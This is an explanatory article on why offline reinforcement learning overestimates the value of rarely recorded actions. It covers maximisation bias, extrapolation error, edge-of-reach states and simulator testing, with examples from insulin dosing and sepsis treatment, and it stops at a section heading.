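# Value overestimation in offline reinforcement learning, and when simulator tests expose unsafe policies

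## What is an off-policy value estimate, and what does a simulator test add?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make a series of decisions, each of which changes the situation for the next. The program normally learns by trial and error, acting, receiving a score, and adjusting. In offline reinforcement learning, it instead works from a fixed set of records of what other people or machines did, and derives a rule that should do better. Before anyone lets that rule dose a patient or steer a car, they need to know how good it is, and the easiest way to find out is to estimate its performance from records as well. Such estimates can be far too high, particularly for rules that take actions the records hardly contain, some of which are dangerous. The main alternative is to run the rule in a simulator, where a bad decision hurts nobody.

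### One patient on an insulin drip

Suppose a nurse sets the insulin infusion rate for an intensive care patient every hour. Too little insulin leaves the patient's blood glucose high, and too much can lower it enough to kill. The *state*, $s$, is the information available for each decision: the latest glucose reading, the current rate, recent food and other drugs. The *action*, $a$, is the new rate. The *reward*, $r$, is a number that scores what happens next on a scale chosen by a designer, for instance +1 for an hour in the target range of 70 to 180 mg/dL, 0 for an hour outside it, and a large negative number for a dangerous low. A *policy*, $\pi$, is a rule that maps each state to an action, or to probabilities over several actions.

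The *return* of one episode, here one patient's whole infusion, is the sum of its rewards, with later rewards shrunk by a *discount factor* $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

With $\gamma = 0.95$ per hour, an hour in range a day from now adds 0.29 to the return instead of 1. The *value* of a policy is its expected return, the average over all the ways an episode might go. The *Q-function* $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the expected return if the nurse sets rate $a$ in state $s$ now and policy $\pi$ makes every later decision.

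An equation named after the mathematician Richard Bellman ties this hour's Q-value to the next hour's. For a fixed policy, Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, a widely used tutorial, give it in this form:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim T(\cdot|s,a),\; a' \sim \pi(\cdot|s')}\big[\,Q^{\pi}(s',a')\,\big]$$

Here $T$ stands for the probabilities with which the patient's body moves from one state to the next, $s'$ is the next state, and $a'$ is the action that the policy takes there. The value of a dose is the reward it earns now plus the discounted value of carrying on from wherever it leads. An algorithm that is looking for the best possible policy, and has no particular one to assess, assumes that the next action will be whichever has the highest Q-value. That rule is the *greedy* policy, and its equation has a maximum in place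 of the policy's own choice:

$$Q^{*}(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim T(\cdot|s,a)}\big[\,\max_{a'} Q^{*}(s',a')\,\big]$$

Suppose a dose earns a reward of 1 and leads to a state with two options, holding the rate (Q-value 6) or raising it (Q-value 8). With a discount factor of 0.95, the dose is worth 1 + 0.95 × 7 = 7.65 under a policy that picks each option half the time, and 1 + 0.95 × 8 = 8.6 under the greedy policy. If the 8 is wrong, the whole error, discounted by 0.95, enters the greedy estimate.

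Neither equation requires a complete episode. A single recorded hour supplies a state, an action, a reward and a next state, and the algorithm fills in the remaining term from its current estimate of $Q$, which is called *bootstrapping*. Repeating this step for a fixed policy converges on the true Q-function if the calculation is exact and covers every state and action, but the records contain only the states and actions that occurred.

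### Learning without trials

Frost and Harris (2026), in *Insulin4RL*, assembled a real version of the insulin case from a Massachusetts hospital's records. It contains 376,310 decisions on 12,209 intensive-care patients, one at each glucose measurement, when staff continued the infusion, stopped it or changed its rate. The *behaviour policy* is the one that produced the data, in this case the clinicians' collective habits. The *target policy* is the new one that somebody wants to assess. *Coverage*, or support, is how well the data contain the states and actions that the target policy would produce. Frost and Harris removed rate changes of more than 5.5 units per hour as outliers, partly to keep learned policies within a safer range. If a policy could still raise the rate by 8 units per hour in one step, the dataset would contain no example of that action, and the action's Q-value would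 be pure extrapolation.

A learner that explores on patients has to give bad doses to find out that they are bad. Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026), in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, point out that this would expose patients to risks that only a formal trial could justify. Levine and colleagues raise much the same concern about half-trained treatment policies, and they also list autonomous driving as a field where collecting data by trial is dangerous. Industrial operators have the further problem that they have only one plant and cannot return it to its earlier state after a bad valve setting. With robot arms, the objection is often just the labor, since each real trial may need a person to lay out the scene, reset it and deal with failures.

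An offline learner cannot correct its estimates by acting on them. A learner with access to the world tends to take an action it overrates, get a poor result, and lower the estimate. In *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) isolated the effect of losing this correction. They trained pairs of networks of the same design on Atari games. One network in each pair played, and both learned from the same stream of play in the same order. The passive network generally failed to learn from data that were good enough for its partner. In about 12 of 57 games, it strongly overestimated some Q-values, and the overestimation grew during training.

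In *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL*, Chen, Shi and colleagues (2025) found a similar loss across 31 tasks in learners that practise inside a model of the world fitted to their data. In a small maze, the active learner's final route ran through cells with a median of 650 visits in its training data. An offline learner with the same data took a route through cells with a median of 54.5 visits and never reached the goal. An adaptive scheme recovered the active learner's performance with new interactions equal to 6% of the offline dataset.

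A learned policy's mistakes can compound even when the records show the best action for every state they contain. Levine and colleagues describe a learner that copies those actions with a small error rate $\epsilon$. Over $H$ decisions, the number of mistakes can grow, up to a constant, with $H^2\epsilon$, because a mistake can lead to an unfamiliar state where another is more likely. If the learner can also collect correct answers for the states that its own policy reaches, the number grows only with $H\epsilon$. For 48 hourly decisions and a 1% error rate, ignoring constants, that is about 23 mistakes in the first case and 0.5 in the second.

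### Four numbers that people call "the value"

Much confusion about offline results comes from mixing up four figures.

| Number | Whose decisions it describes | How one gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded return | The behaviour policy | Add up the rewards in the records |
| Learner's own Q-value | The target policy | Read the Q-function from training at the starting states |
| Off-policy estimate | The target policy | Make a separate calculation on records, with the policy held fixed |
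| Measured return | The target policy | Run the policy many times and average |

The recorded return is observed directly, but it measures the policy that generated the data, not the target policy. It serves as a baseline. A claim that a new policy "beats the clinicians" usually compares one of the two estimates for the target policy with the recorded return, or with an estimate fitted to the clinicians' behaviour. Only the measured return comes from running the target policy, and it is also uncertain. According to *Robust Data-Collection Policy Learning for Low-Variance Online Policy Evaluation* (2026), simple averaging over runs can have high variance.

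*Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Paine, Paduraru and colleagues at DeepMind and Google, 2020) shows how far value estimates can be from measured returns. The researchers trained 256 policies per task on records from simulated robots and other control problems. For each policy, they took the learner's own Q-value and computed a separate off-policy estimate by *fitted Q-evaluation*, which keeps the policy fixed and learns a new Q-function by repeated regression on the recorded transitions. They then ran each policy for 100 episodes. The learners' own values were too high on all tasks. The excess was smallest for plain imitation of the recorded actions and largest for D4PG, an algorithm that favours actions with high Q-values even when the records contain no similar actions. On the simulated humanoid tasks, D4PG ranked best of the three algorithms by its own values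 but worst by measured return. Fitted Q-evaluation substantially reduced the overestimation, but its estimate for D4PG on the humanoid was still far above the measured return.

The value estimate and the simulator result also have to be on the same scale. Frost, Vaidya and Harris trained their insulin policies with $\gamma = 0.99$ and then ran fitted Q-evaluation with $\gamma = 1$, so that its output would approximate the undiscounted sum of rewards that their simulator returns. Otherwise, discounting alone could have caused part of any gap between the two.

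### Estimating from someone else's data

*Off-policy evaluation* means estimating a target policy's value from data that another policy, the behaviour policy, produced. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists four methods: fit a value function, reweight the recorded episodes, fit a model of how one state leads to the next, or reweight the states by how often each policy would visit them. All four assume that the behaviour policy had some chance of taking every action the target policy would take, and that the records contain whatever the operators were reacting to. If a nurse cut the insulin because the patient looked clammy, and nobody charted the clamminess, the data give a false picture of the cut's effect. In medicine these methods are, by Frost and Harris's account, the de facto standard for judging safety and efficacy, and most published studies use only the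 records. Some studies have no simulator to test in. *Reinforcement Learning for Intraoperative Hypotension Management*, which covers blood pressure during surgery, relies on reweighted physician records for that reason.

### Running the policy

Vandergrift, Elelimy and White (2026), in *RL Researchers Need to Distinguish Between Solving Simulators and Using Simulators*, define a simulator as software that implements the dynamics of an environment without real consequences. It computes transitions and rewards, and the user can reset it to any state. A *simulator test* runs the target policy in closed loop in this software. For example, the policy reads a virtual patient's glucose and sets an insulin rate, the software computes the next reading, and the policy responds to that reading. If an overdose at 2 a.m. causes low glucose at 3 a.m., the policy must then respond to the low it caused.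 Fitted Q-evaluation doesn't compute the 3 a.m. reading. It only predicts a score for everything that follows the dose, using data from patients who may never have received a similar one. The simulator computes what follows the dose, so the tester can count episodes of low glucose directly.

Frost and colleagues ran such a test with 30 virtual patients who have type 1 diabetes. They used 18 for training and 6 for tuning, and ran the finished policies on the remaining 6, with 30 episodes of up to 48 hours for each. Glucose below 10 or above 600 mg/dL ended an episode early. *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces MedGym, a set of patient simulators that uses the same approach: a policy learns from a fixed dataset on 100 virtual patients and is evaluated in closed-loop runs on 10 others.

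The source of the simulator matters a great deal. Frost and colleagues' virtual patients come from the UVA/Padova simulator, which is built on known physiology and gives each patient a particular insulin sensitivity, glycogen store and rate of stomach emptying. The US Food and Drug Administration accepts it as a substitute for animal studies before human trials. Process engineers have comparable tools for chemical plants, such as Aspen HYSYS. Because the UVA/Padova equations do not come from the dosing records under study, they can give a sensible answer for a dose that no clinician in those records chose. They can also be wrong about real patients, so a return measured in the simulator shows only how the policy performs in the simulator.

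A *learned model*, by contrast, is a simulator fitted to recorded data. Medical researchers often call theirs "digital twins". Li, Li and Li (2026) review work on heart pumps in *Digital Twins and Offline Reinforcement Learning for Mechanical Circulatory Support Decisions*, and argue that a model fitted to the same records as the policy cannot be used to certify it independently. Wherever the policy departs from past practice, the model is extrapolating too. Fitting a transition model is one of the four methods of off-policy evaluation, so a test inside such a model is another off-policy estimate.

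A simulator's estimate may not even be more accurate than an off-policy estimate. In *RoboFQE*, Deng, Shin and colleagues (2026) compared fitted Q-evaluation, an off-policy method, with learned video models that generate simulated robot footage. On their longest arm-manipulation tasks, the error in the estimated return was 5.63% for fitted Q-evaluation and 54.4% for the best video model, whose small prediction errors compounded from frame to frame.

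### Aggressive, unsafe and high-scoring policies

An *aggressive policy* acts more strongly, or closer to a safety limit, than the recorded operators did. It might raise the insulin drip faster or aim for a glucose level closer to 70 mg/dL. An *unsafe action* causes a *constraint violation* (the crossing of a safety limit), or makes one unacceptably likely, in the state where the policy takes it. Four extra units an hour may be reasonable at 400 mg/dL but an overdose at 80. A more aggressive policy could therefore be an improvement if the clinicians in the records were too timid, while a passive policy that withholds insulin as glucose climbs past 600 is unsafe.

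A policy can have a high expected return and still cause rare disasters, because the expected return is an average. Suppose a dosing policy earns 100 in 98% of episodes and causes a severe low, with a return of −500, in the other 2%. Its value is 98 − 10 = 88. A more cautious policy that earns 80 every time and never causes a severe low has a value of 80, so it ranks below the first. The ranking reverses if the designer scores a severe low at worse than −900. Because that reversal depends on the scoring and not on how often either policy causes harm, the violation rate needs to be counted separately.

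Frost and colleagues' simulator subtracted 10,000 from the reward whenever extreme glucose ended an episode early. Even with this heavy penalty, the highest returns came from policies trained on records with their natural timing, while the fewest early endings tended to come from policies trained on records resampled to one decision every ten minutes.

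## Why does learning from recorded data overrate actions that were rarely tried?

When Paine and colleagues compared learners' Q-values with measured returns, the Q-values were too high on every task. Random errors alone would make some estimates too high and others too low. The bias is upward because the learner picks the action with the highest estimate, and an estimate can be highest either because the action is good or because its error is large and positive. In recorded data, the errors tend to be largest for actions that the operators rarely took. Bootstrapping then carries those errors into the values of well-recorded actions.

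### The highest of several noisy estimates

Suppose five insulin rates are equally good for a patient, each with a true Q-value of 10, and a learner estimates them at 9.2, 9.7, 10.1, 10.3 and 10.7. The estimates are right on average, but the greedy equation takes the maximum, so the learner values the state at 10.7. With new, independent errors, a different rate might have the highest estimate, but if each estimate is as likely to be high as low, there is only a 1-in-32 chance that none of the five exceeds 10. This overestimation is called *maximisation bias*, and it is related to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often whoever most overrated the item.

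Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how large the bias can be. They assumed that $m$ actions have the same true value and that the errors are independent and spread evenly between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$. The average overestimation in one update is then

$$c = \gamma\,\varepsilon\,\frac{m-1}{m+1}$$

The errors are like $m$ random points on a line from $-\varepsilon$ to $\varepsilon$, which they cut into $m+1$ gaps with an average length of $2\varepsilon/(m+1)$. The highest point therefore sits, on average, one gap below the top, at $\varepsilon(m-1)/(m+1)$. The factor $\gamma$ appears because the target discounts the next state's value. With errors of this kind, $c$ is also an upper bound on the bias, which falls to zero if the best action is so much better than the rest that its error range doesn't overlap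 theirs. Thrun and Schwartz expected a bias near the maximum in fine-grained navigation, where many moves lead to about equally good places, and a small one in games with few good moves. Drug dosing looks more like navigation, since neighbouring doses usually have about the same effect.

With five actions, $c$ is $0.67\gamma\varepsilon$. With 13,440, the size of one action space for ventilator settings, it is $0.99985\gamma\varepsilon$. These values understate the effect of having many actions, because the errors here cannot exceed $\varepsilon$. If the errors instead follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, the highest estimate is on average about $1.2\sigma$ too high with five actions and $3.9\sigma$ with 13,440.

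There is also a lower bound, which needs no assumption about the shape or independence of the errors. van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, considered estimates that are correct on average across the $m$ actions of a state, where all true values are equal, but that have a mean squared error of $C$. The highest estimate must then be too high by at least

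$$\sqrt{\frac{C}{m-1}}$$

With $C = 1$, the guaranteed overestimate is 0.5 for five actions but only 0.0086 for 13,440. The guarantee weakens because it has to cover the unlikely case where one estimate is far too low and all the others are too high by the same small amount. But in van Hasselt and colleagues' simulations with normally distributed errors, the bias grew with the number of actions.

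The bias also builds up over repeated updates. If the value of every next state is already too high by $b$, the new targets are too high by $\gamma b$, plus another $c$ from taking the maximum again. The total stops growing when $b = c + \gamma b$, which gives

$$b = \frac{c}{1-\gamma}$$

In the insulin example, each hour in range earns 1 and $\gamma$ is 0.95, so no policy can have a value above 20. With errors of up to 1, five actions give $c = 0.63$ and an accumulated bias of 12.7. With 13,440 actions, the accumulated bias is 19, close to the maximum possible value. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the multiplier would be 100 instead of 20. These biases are worst cases because they assume that all actions are equally good in every state, but large overestimates do occur. In a simulated robot task where no true value could exceed 1, Thrun and Schwartz frequently saw one type of network learn values at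 least 10 too high.

Overestimation does harm when the errors are uneven, because bootstrapping turns them into wrong information about which states are worth reaching. Adding the same amount to every Q-value would not change the ranking of actions, so the policy would stay the same. Van Hasselt and colleagues saw the harm in DQN, a widely used deep-learning version of Q-learning. In the Atari games where DQN's overestimation was most extreme, its scores dropped when the overestimation began.

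### Choosing with one estimate and scoring with another

A learner can remove the upward bias by choosing the action with one set of estimates and valuing it with a second set, made from separate data. Van Hasselt proposed this method in *Double Q-learning* (2010). If the first set ranks the fifth insulin rate highest, at 10.7, and the second set values that rate at 9.8, the learner uses 9.8. The second set also has errors, but they did not affect the choice, so they are as likely to be negative as positive.

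van Hasselt's demonstration was roulette. The learner could place any of 170 one-dollar bets, nearly all of which lose 5.3 cents on average, or walk away with nothing. After 100,000 rounds, each of which updated every action, ordinary Q-learning with a standard step-size schedule valued all the bets between $22.63 and $22.67. Double Q-learning approached the true values much faster. Every bet had been tried 100,000 times, so poor coverage cannot explain the error. Random payoffs and a maximum were enough.

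This remedy can instead underestimate values. If an inferior action has the highest estimate in the first set, the second set gives an unbiased estimate of that action's value, which is below the value of the best action. *On the Estimation Bias in Double Q-Learning* (Ren, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) gives a two-state example. In the first state, one action gives a reward of 1.1 and returns to the same state, while the other gives a reward of 1 and leads to a state that gives a reward of 1 at every step forever. With $\gamma = 0.99$, staying is worth 110 and leaving is worth 100. With random errors of up to 1, double Q-learning can settle on the correct value of 110, but it can also stall near 100.2 or 101.2. At 100.2, it picks the better action only 62% of the time.

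With neural networks it is hard to keep the two sets of estimates separate. Double DQN, the deep version by van Hasselt and colleagues, uses an older copy of the first network instead of training a second one, and the copy shares many of the first network's errors. Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025) report in *Deep Double Q-learning* that Double DQN still overestimated in 56 of 57 Atari games. They trained two Q-functions that shared most of a network, which reduced the overestimation in 42 games and raised the overall score by 31%. Less overestimation does not automatically mean a better policy, however, since fully separate networks reduced it further, often to the point of underestimation, but raised the score by only 23%. When they also gave the separate networks separate data, performance dropped substantially.

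None of this solves the main offline problem, which is overestimating actions that are missing from the data. One could split a hospital's records in half and train a Q-function on each half. Their errors for common rate changes would be largely independent. But if the hospital never raised the rate by 8 units per hour in one step, neither half contains an example, and both Q-functions can greatly overestimate that action's value.

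### Actions that the records do not contain

Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, coined the term *extrapolation error* for the error in the values of states and actions that the data do not cover. They proved that when the Q-function is a table with one entry for each state and action, Q-learning on a fixed dataset converges to the correct values for a different environment. In that environment, each recorded action leads to the next states with the frequencies found in the data, and each unrecorded action ends the episode with a reward equal to its initial value in the table. The learned value of an untried action therefore depends on how the table was initialized, not on what the action would do. If the table starts at 0, untried actions look better than tried ones when recorded actions are worth about −5, and much worse when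 recorded actions are worth about 12.

A neural network fits one function to all the recorded examples instead of storing a separate value for each action, so its estimates away from those examples depend on the function's shape. van Hasselt and colleagues showed how taking the maximum of such estimates leads to overestimation. They used ten actions with identical true values and fitted a polynomial to exact, noise-free values for each, leaving out different states for each action. The highest of the ten estimates exceeded the true value at almost every state. A more flexible polynomial matched every sample but had larger errors at the missing states, which increased the overestimation.

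Fujimoto and colleagues list two further sources of error, which also affect actions that are rare but not absent from the records. If only three patients received a particular dose and all happened to do well, the records give a false picture of the dose's outcomes. Because training draws examples at random from the records, the network is trained mostly on common situations and fits worst in the unusual ones that a new policy may choose.

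These errors would matter less if they stayed where the data are thin. They spread because the *next action* in each target comes from the learner's own policy and not from the records. Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, express the result as a recursion. Let $\zeta_k(s,a)$ be the distance between the estimate and the optimal value after $k$ rounds of updating, and $\delta_k(s,a)$ the distance between the new estimate and its target in round $k$. Then

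$$\zeta_k(s,a) \;\le\; \delta_k(s,a) + \gamma \max_{a'} \mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[\zeta_{k-1}(s',a')\big]$$

Training directly lowers $\delta_k$ only for recorded state-action pairs. The second term can carry the error of any action in the next state, recorded or not, back into the value of a recorded action. An ordinary 1-unit increase can therefore be overvalued because it leads to a state where the network overrates an 8-unit increase.

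To see how much damage this does, Fujimoto and colleagues trained learners on three kinds of data from Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. Every learner used DDPG, which trains one network to estimate Q-values and another to choose actions with high estimates.

- In the first test, a DDPG learner explored with heavy random noise for a million steps, and a second learner then trained on everything it had recorded.
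- In the second, two learners trained side by side on identical data, but only one of them controlled the robot.
- In the third, a trained expert supplied a million recorded steps.

In all three tests, the learner without control of the robot did much worse than the one that had collected the data. The side-by-side test is the most informative because both learners used the same algorithm and data. The learner without control fell well short in every trial, and its value estimates diverged while the other learner's stayed stable. (Ostrovski and colleagues later used much the same design with paired Atari networks.) With the expert data, the learner soon began choosing actions the expert would not have taken, because its Q-function overrated them, and it failed to learn the task. An expert's records contain few mistakes, so they give a Q-function little evidence of how bad mistakes are.

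*Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) found a similar pattern in Atari games. Existing algorithms trained on data recorded from a single policy did worse than that policy, and the algorithms that performed best also had stable value estimates.

### Why more of the same data need not help

The problem does not appear to be ordinary overfitting, which a larger dataset would cure. Kumar and colleagues tested larger datasets of expert data from HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. The learned policy's actual returns were negative while its Q-values were so large that the researchers plotted them on a logarithmic scale, and adding samples did not close the gap.

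More records reduce the random error for actions that operators take, but a dataset a thousand times larger still contains no examples of an action they never take. Even a large dataset can contain few examples of a rare action. If clinicians made a certain rate change once in 10,000 decisions, the 376,310 decisions in Frost and Harris's insulin dataset would contain about 38 examples, spread over patients with very different glucose levels.

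Different data can help. Chen and colleagues treated the later, more skilled half of a learner's history as expert data. Offline learners did worse when trained on that half than on the full history. They generally did better with data from a policy that sought out situations where several learned models disagreed, and often outperformed the learner that had collected the data. Undirected variety is not always enough, as the failure on Fujimoto and colleagues' noisy data shows. Exploration can also produce too much irrelevant data, which is why Chen and colleagues' learners did much worse on two hard tasks with pure exploration data than with data from a policy pursuing the task.

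### Improving repeatedly on the same records

Most offline algorithms repeatedly estimate the current policy's Q-function from the records, then shift the policy toward actions with higher estimates. In *Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation*, Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues (2021) asked what happens if the algorithm stops after one round. This version estimates the Q-function of the *behaviour policy*, which produced the records, and improves on that policy once, so it never has to evaluate any other policy.

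They compared this with several complete rounds and with the usual approach of alternating after every small training step. They used the same penalty for departing from the behaviour policy in all three versions and tuned each version's settings separately. In the scores below, 100 is roughly expert performance.

| Recorded data | One round | Several full rounds | Continuous alternation |
|---|---|---|---|
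| HalfCheetah, medium-skill policy | 55.6 | 40.8 | 47.4 |
| Walker2d, medium-skill policy | 85.6 | 75.9 | 75.4 |
| Hopper, medium-skill policy | 83.3 | 53.0 | 54.2 |
| HalfCheetah, random policy | 6.9 | 13.7 | 16.3 |

Brandfonbrener and colleagues give two reasons why repetition often hurts. One is distribution shift: as the policy moves away from the recorded behaviour, fewer records bear on its value. The other is what they call *iterative error exploitation*. Suppose that fitting the records leaves an error $e(s,a)$ for each state and action, and that these errors are about the same whichever policy the learner is evaluating, because they come from the same data. The estimated Q-function is then

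$$\hat{Q}^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) + \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t} e(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

The second term has the form of a Q-function in which the errors are the rewards. A policy that maximises the estimate therefore collects positive errors just as it collects rewards. Each round of improvement can move the policy further toward states and actions with large errors, which are usually those with little data.

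In one example, a grid has one good square that always gives a reward of 1 and many bad squares whose rewards average −0.5 with a standard deviation of 1. If the data contain a single visit to a bad square, there is a 31% chance that the recorded reward was positive. With many such squares, some will look good by luck. One round of policy improvement does little harm, but further rounds reuse the same lucky rewards and spread the resulting overestimates across the grid.

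To separate the two causes in a robot task, the researchers saved policies at various points in training on the medium-skill HalfCheetah data. They ran each policy three times from each of 1,000 recorded state-action pairs to measure the true Q-value. They then compared it with estimates from the Q-function used in training and from a new Q-function trained from scratch on a separate sample of the same behaviour policy's data. The training Q-function came to overestimate values. The new one did not share this bias, although its squared error also tended to grow as the policy moved away from the recorded behaviour.

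The independent data had the same coverage problem as the original data, so poor coverage alone does not explain the upward bias in this experiment. Much of the bias arose because the same errors affected both the choice of policy and the estimate of its value. Fresh data from the same operators can remove that part of the bias, but the larger errors from distribution shift remain.

Several rounds sometimes work better than one, as the last row of the table shows. Random behaviour covers many actions but is a poor starting point, so a learner gains more from several rounds. Repetition spreads real information about distant rewards as well as errors, and it helps when coverage is good enough to keep the errors small. In experiments that mixed random HalfCheetah data with data from the medium-skill policy, a surprisingly small share of medium-skill data was enough for one round to do better.

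### The same error when learning inside a model

If the records do not show what follows an 8-unit increase, the learner can simulate one with a learned model and train on the result. Most methods of this kind subtract a penalty from the reward wherever the model is uncertain, because it may be wrong about unfamiliar actions. This reasoning implies that a perfect model would need no penalty and would give the best results.

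Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* by replacing the learned model with the true dynamics of the simulated robots and leaving the rest of the procedure unchanged. On five of nine datasets, the score of a leading method fell by 84% or more. On Walker2d with medium-skill data, it fell from 87.7 to 7.2. The score fell by 31% on Hopper with mixed data, and changed by between +1% and −22% on the three HalfCheetah datasets. The result applies to all methods that penalize model uncertainty, because without that uncertainty the penalties are zero and the methods become identical.

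The cause is the length of the simulated runs. Small model errors compound, so these methods start from a recorded state and simulate only a few steps, $k$, before starting again from another. An *edge-of-reach* state is one that some policy can reach at step $k$ but none can reach earlier. It appears in the training data as a next state, so the learner uses its Q-value in a target. But the run always ends there, so the learner never tries an action from it and never updates its value.

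Suppose a model simulates five hours of insulin treatment from each recorded state, and glucose can reach 40 mg/dL only if the patient gets the maximum dose for all five hours. Even if the model predicts this fall perfectly, it never simulates the sixth hour, so the network has to extrapolate the value of being at 40. If that value is too high, the learner will overrate five hours of maximum dosing.

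Sims and colleagues observed this in a simple two-dimensional world with exact dynamics and runs of 10 steps instead of the full 30. Performance improved at first, but then the policy began to head for unfamiliar regions, and once it reached edge-of-reach states, the Q-values grew without limit. The final policy ignored the rewards and moved toward an arbitrary state at the edge. The problem disappeared when the researchers inserted correct values for only the edge-of-reach states, 0.4% of states during training.

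False rewards in the learned model could not explain the exploding Q-values on the robot tasks, because the rewards would have had to be around 100 million and they stayed below 10. The uncertainty penalties in earlier methods seem to have worked partly by accident, since models are usually most uncertain far from the data, where edge-of-reach states also tend to lie. When the true dynamics replaced the learned model, a version that used the lowest of several Q-functions in its targets, with no uncertainty penalty, scored between 76 and 109 on all nine datasets. However, the learned models for these benchmarks are very accurate, and where models are poorer, false predictions could matter as much as edge-of-reach states.

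These problems don't affect tests that run a finished policy through whole episodes in an accurate simulator, because those tests don't need a Q-value to estimate the rewards that would come after a shorter run stopped.

### Why new trials correct the error

An online learner starts with the same kinds of error, but it can correct them by acting. Fujimoto and colleagues point out that overestimation can even be useful here, because it leads the learner to try unfamiliar actions and so collect the data that corrects the error. An offline learner selects the overrated action only when calculating a target. It never takes the action or observes the result, so the data has the same gap on the next pass.

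New trials give the learner evidence about the states and actions its current policy favours, where its overestimates do the most damage, but they do not remove every bias. The Atari learners measured by van Hasselt and colleagues and by Nagarajan and colleagues played throughout their training and still overestimated, because each update takes another maximum over imperfect values.

A better model does not replace that evidence. When Chen and colleagues gave offline learners the active learner's world model, the offline learners nearly caught up in some tasks but remained far behind in others, such as controlling a four-legged robot. In the same study, a small amount of new interaction restored performance. That interaction came from the offline learners' own policies, so it covered the situations those policies led to.

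## Why do the errors often favour aggressive policies, and when do they favour passive ones?

A learner overrates whichever action has the largest positive error, which need not be an aggressive one. If the errors for raising and lowering an insulin rate were equally large and equally likely to be positive, the learned policy would be too passive as often as too aggressive. The errors favour aggressive actions only if they are larger for those actions, or if the records omit those actions' bad outcomes more often than their good ones. Both conditions are common, but in records of very sick patients the errors can favour passive actions instead.

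### A harmful dose that looks safe

Suppose a high dose of some drug gives a result worth +1 in 90% of cases and −10 in the other 10%, so its mean is 0.9 − 1.0 = −0.1. The standard dose always gives +0.5, so it is clearly better. The records contain thousands of standard doses but only five high ones. There is about a 59% chance (0.9⁵) that none of those five patients came to harm, and then the estimate for the high dose is +1, twice the value of the standard dose. If one patient did come to harm, the estimate is −1.2, and more harm would lower it further, so five patients can never give an estimate near the true value of −0.1.

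As with the five equally good insulin rates, the bias comes from picking the highest estimate. In 59% of hospitals with five high doses on record, the learner switches to the high dose, which it estimates at +1. In the rest, it stays with the standard dose, which it estimates at +0.5. Across all these hospitals, its estimate for the chosen dose averages 0.80, but the true average is 0.15.

Rarer and more severe harm is even easier to miss. If the high dose causes harm once in 1,000 uses, and that harm scores −1,099, the mean is still −0.1, but five uses will contain no harm 99.5% of the time. If each use causes harm with probability $p$, the chance of seeing no harm in $n$ uses is $(1-p)^n$. A 95% chance of seeing at least one case requires about $3/p$ uses, which is 30 if harm occurs once in 10 uses and 3,000 if it occurs once in 1,000. A separate estimate of harm, fitted to the same five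 patients, would miss it too.

The direction of the skew determines whether small samples tend to make an action look better or worse than it is. A dose that gives −1 in 90% of cases and +10 in the other 10% has a mean of +0.1, but five uses will usually make it look like a failure, and the learner will underrate it. An action tends to look better than it is when its *bad* outcomes are the rare ones. Operating close to a safety limit often has this pattern, with a small, steady gain until something crosses the limit. Doing nothing can have it too, since an hour without treatment usually does no harm even to a patient who is getting worse. But doing nothing is very common, so the records tend to contain plenty of examples, including ones with bad outcomes.

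### When the rare actions are the strong ones

A well-known system for treating sepsis shows this with real patients. Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the organs, and doctors treat the low blood pressure it causes with intravenous fluids and *vasopressors*, drugs that constrict the blood vessels. *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) presented a learned policy for dosing both, called the AI Clinician. It sorts patients into 750 states and recommends one of 25 actions every four hours, each combining one of five fluid levels with one of five vasopressor levels. The reward is +100 if the patient is alive after 90 days and −100 if not.

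Ji, Oberst and colleagues (2020), in *Trajectory Inspection*, rebuilt the system from its published code and looked for states where the policy recommended treatments that doctors rarely gave. In one such state, the patients' measurements were mostly normal, and doctors most often gave 30 ml of fluid over four hours and no vasopressor. Of the patients treated this way, 148 survived and 13 died. The policy instead recommended 848 ml of fluid and a vasopressor, which only six patients had received, all of whom survived.

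That is very weak evidence for the stronger treatment. If it had the same 8% death rate as the common one, all six patients would survive 60% of the time. Even if it doubled the death rate, all six would survive 35% of the time. One patient whom Ji and colleagues followed through this state was recovering well from heart bypass surgery. An earlier scan had shown signs of fluid in her lungs, and her doctors were giving her drugs to remove fluid. The policy would have restarted large doses of both treatments.

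Other states showed the same pattern. In the 100 states where doctors had most rarely chosen the recommended action, the records held an average of 6.4 examples of it, compared with 154.5 of the usual choice. Doctors usually gave no vasopressor in 99 of those states, but the policy recommended one in 87, including a large dose in 49. The code discarded any action with fewer than five examples in a state, but the high-dose case shows that five examples give little protection.

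Even a policy with no preference for vasopressors could produce numbers like these. Of the 25 actions, 20 include a vasopressor. If the usual action has none and the learner picks one of the other 24 at random, it will choose a vasopressor 83% of the time, and half of those doses will be large. This comparison is rough because the five-example minimum changes the odds from state to state. When the usual action is at the low end of the dose range, most of the rare alternatives are stronger, so a learner that overrates rare actions will look aggressive.

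### Other ways for a strong action to look safe

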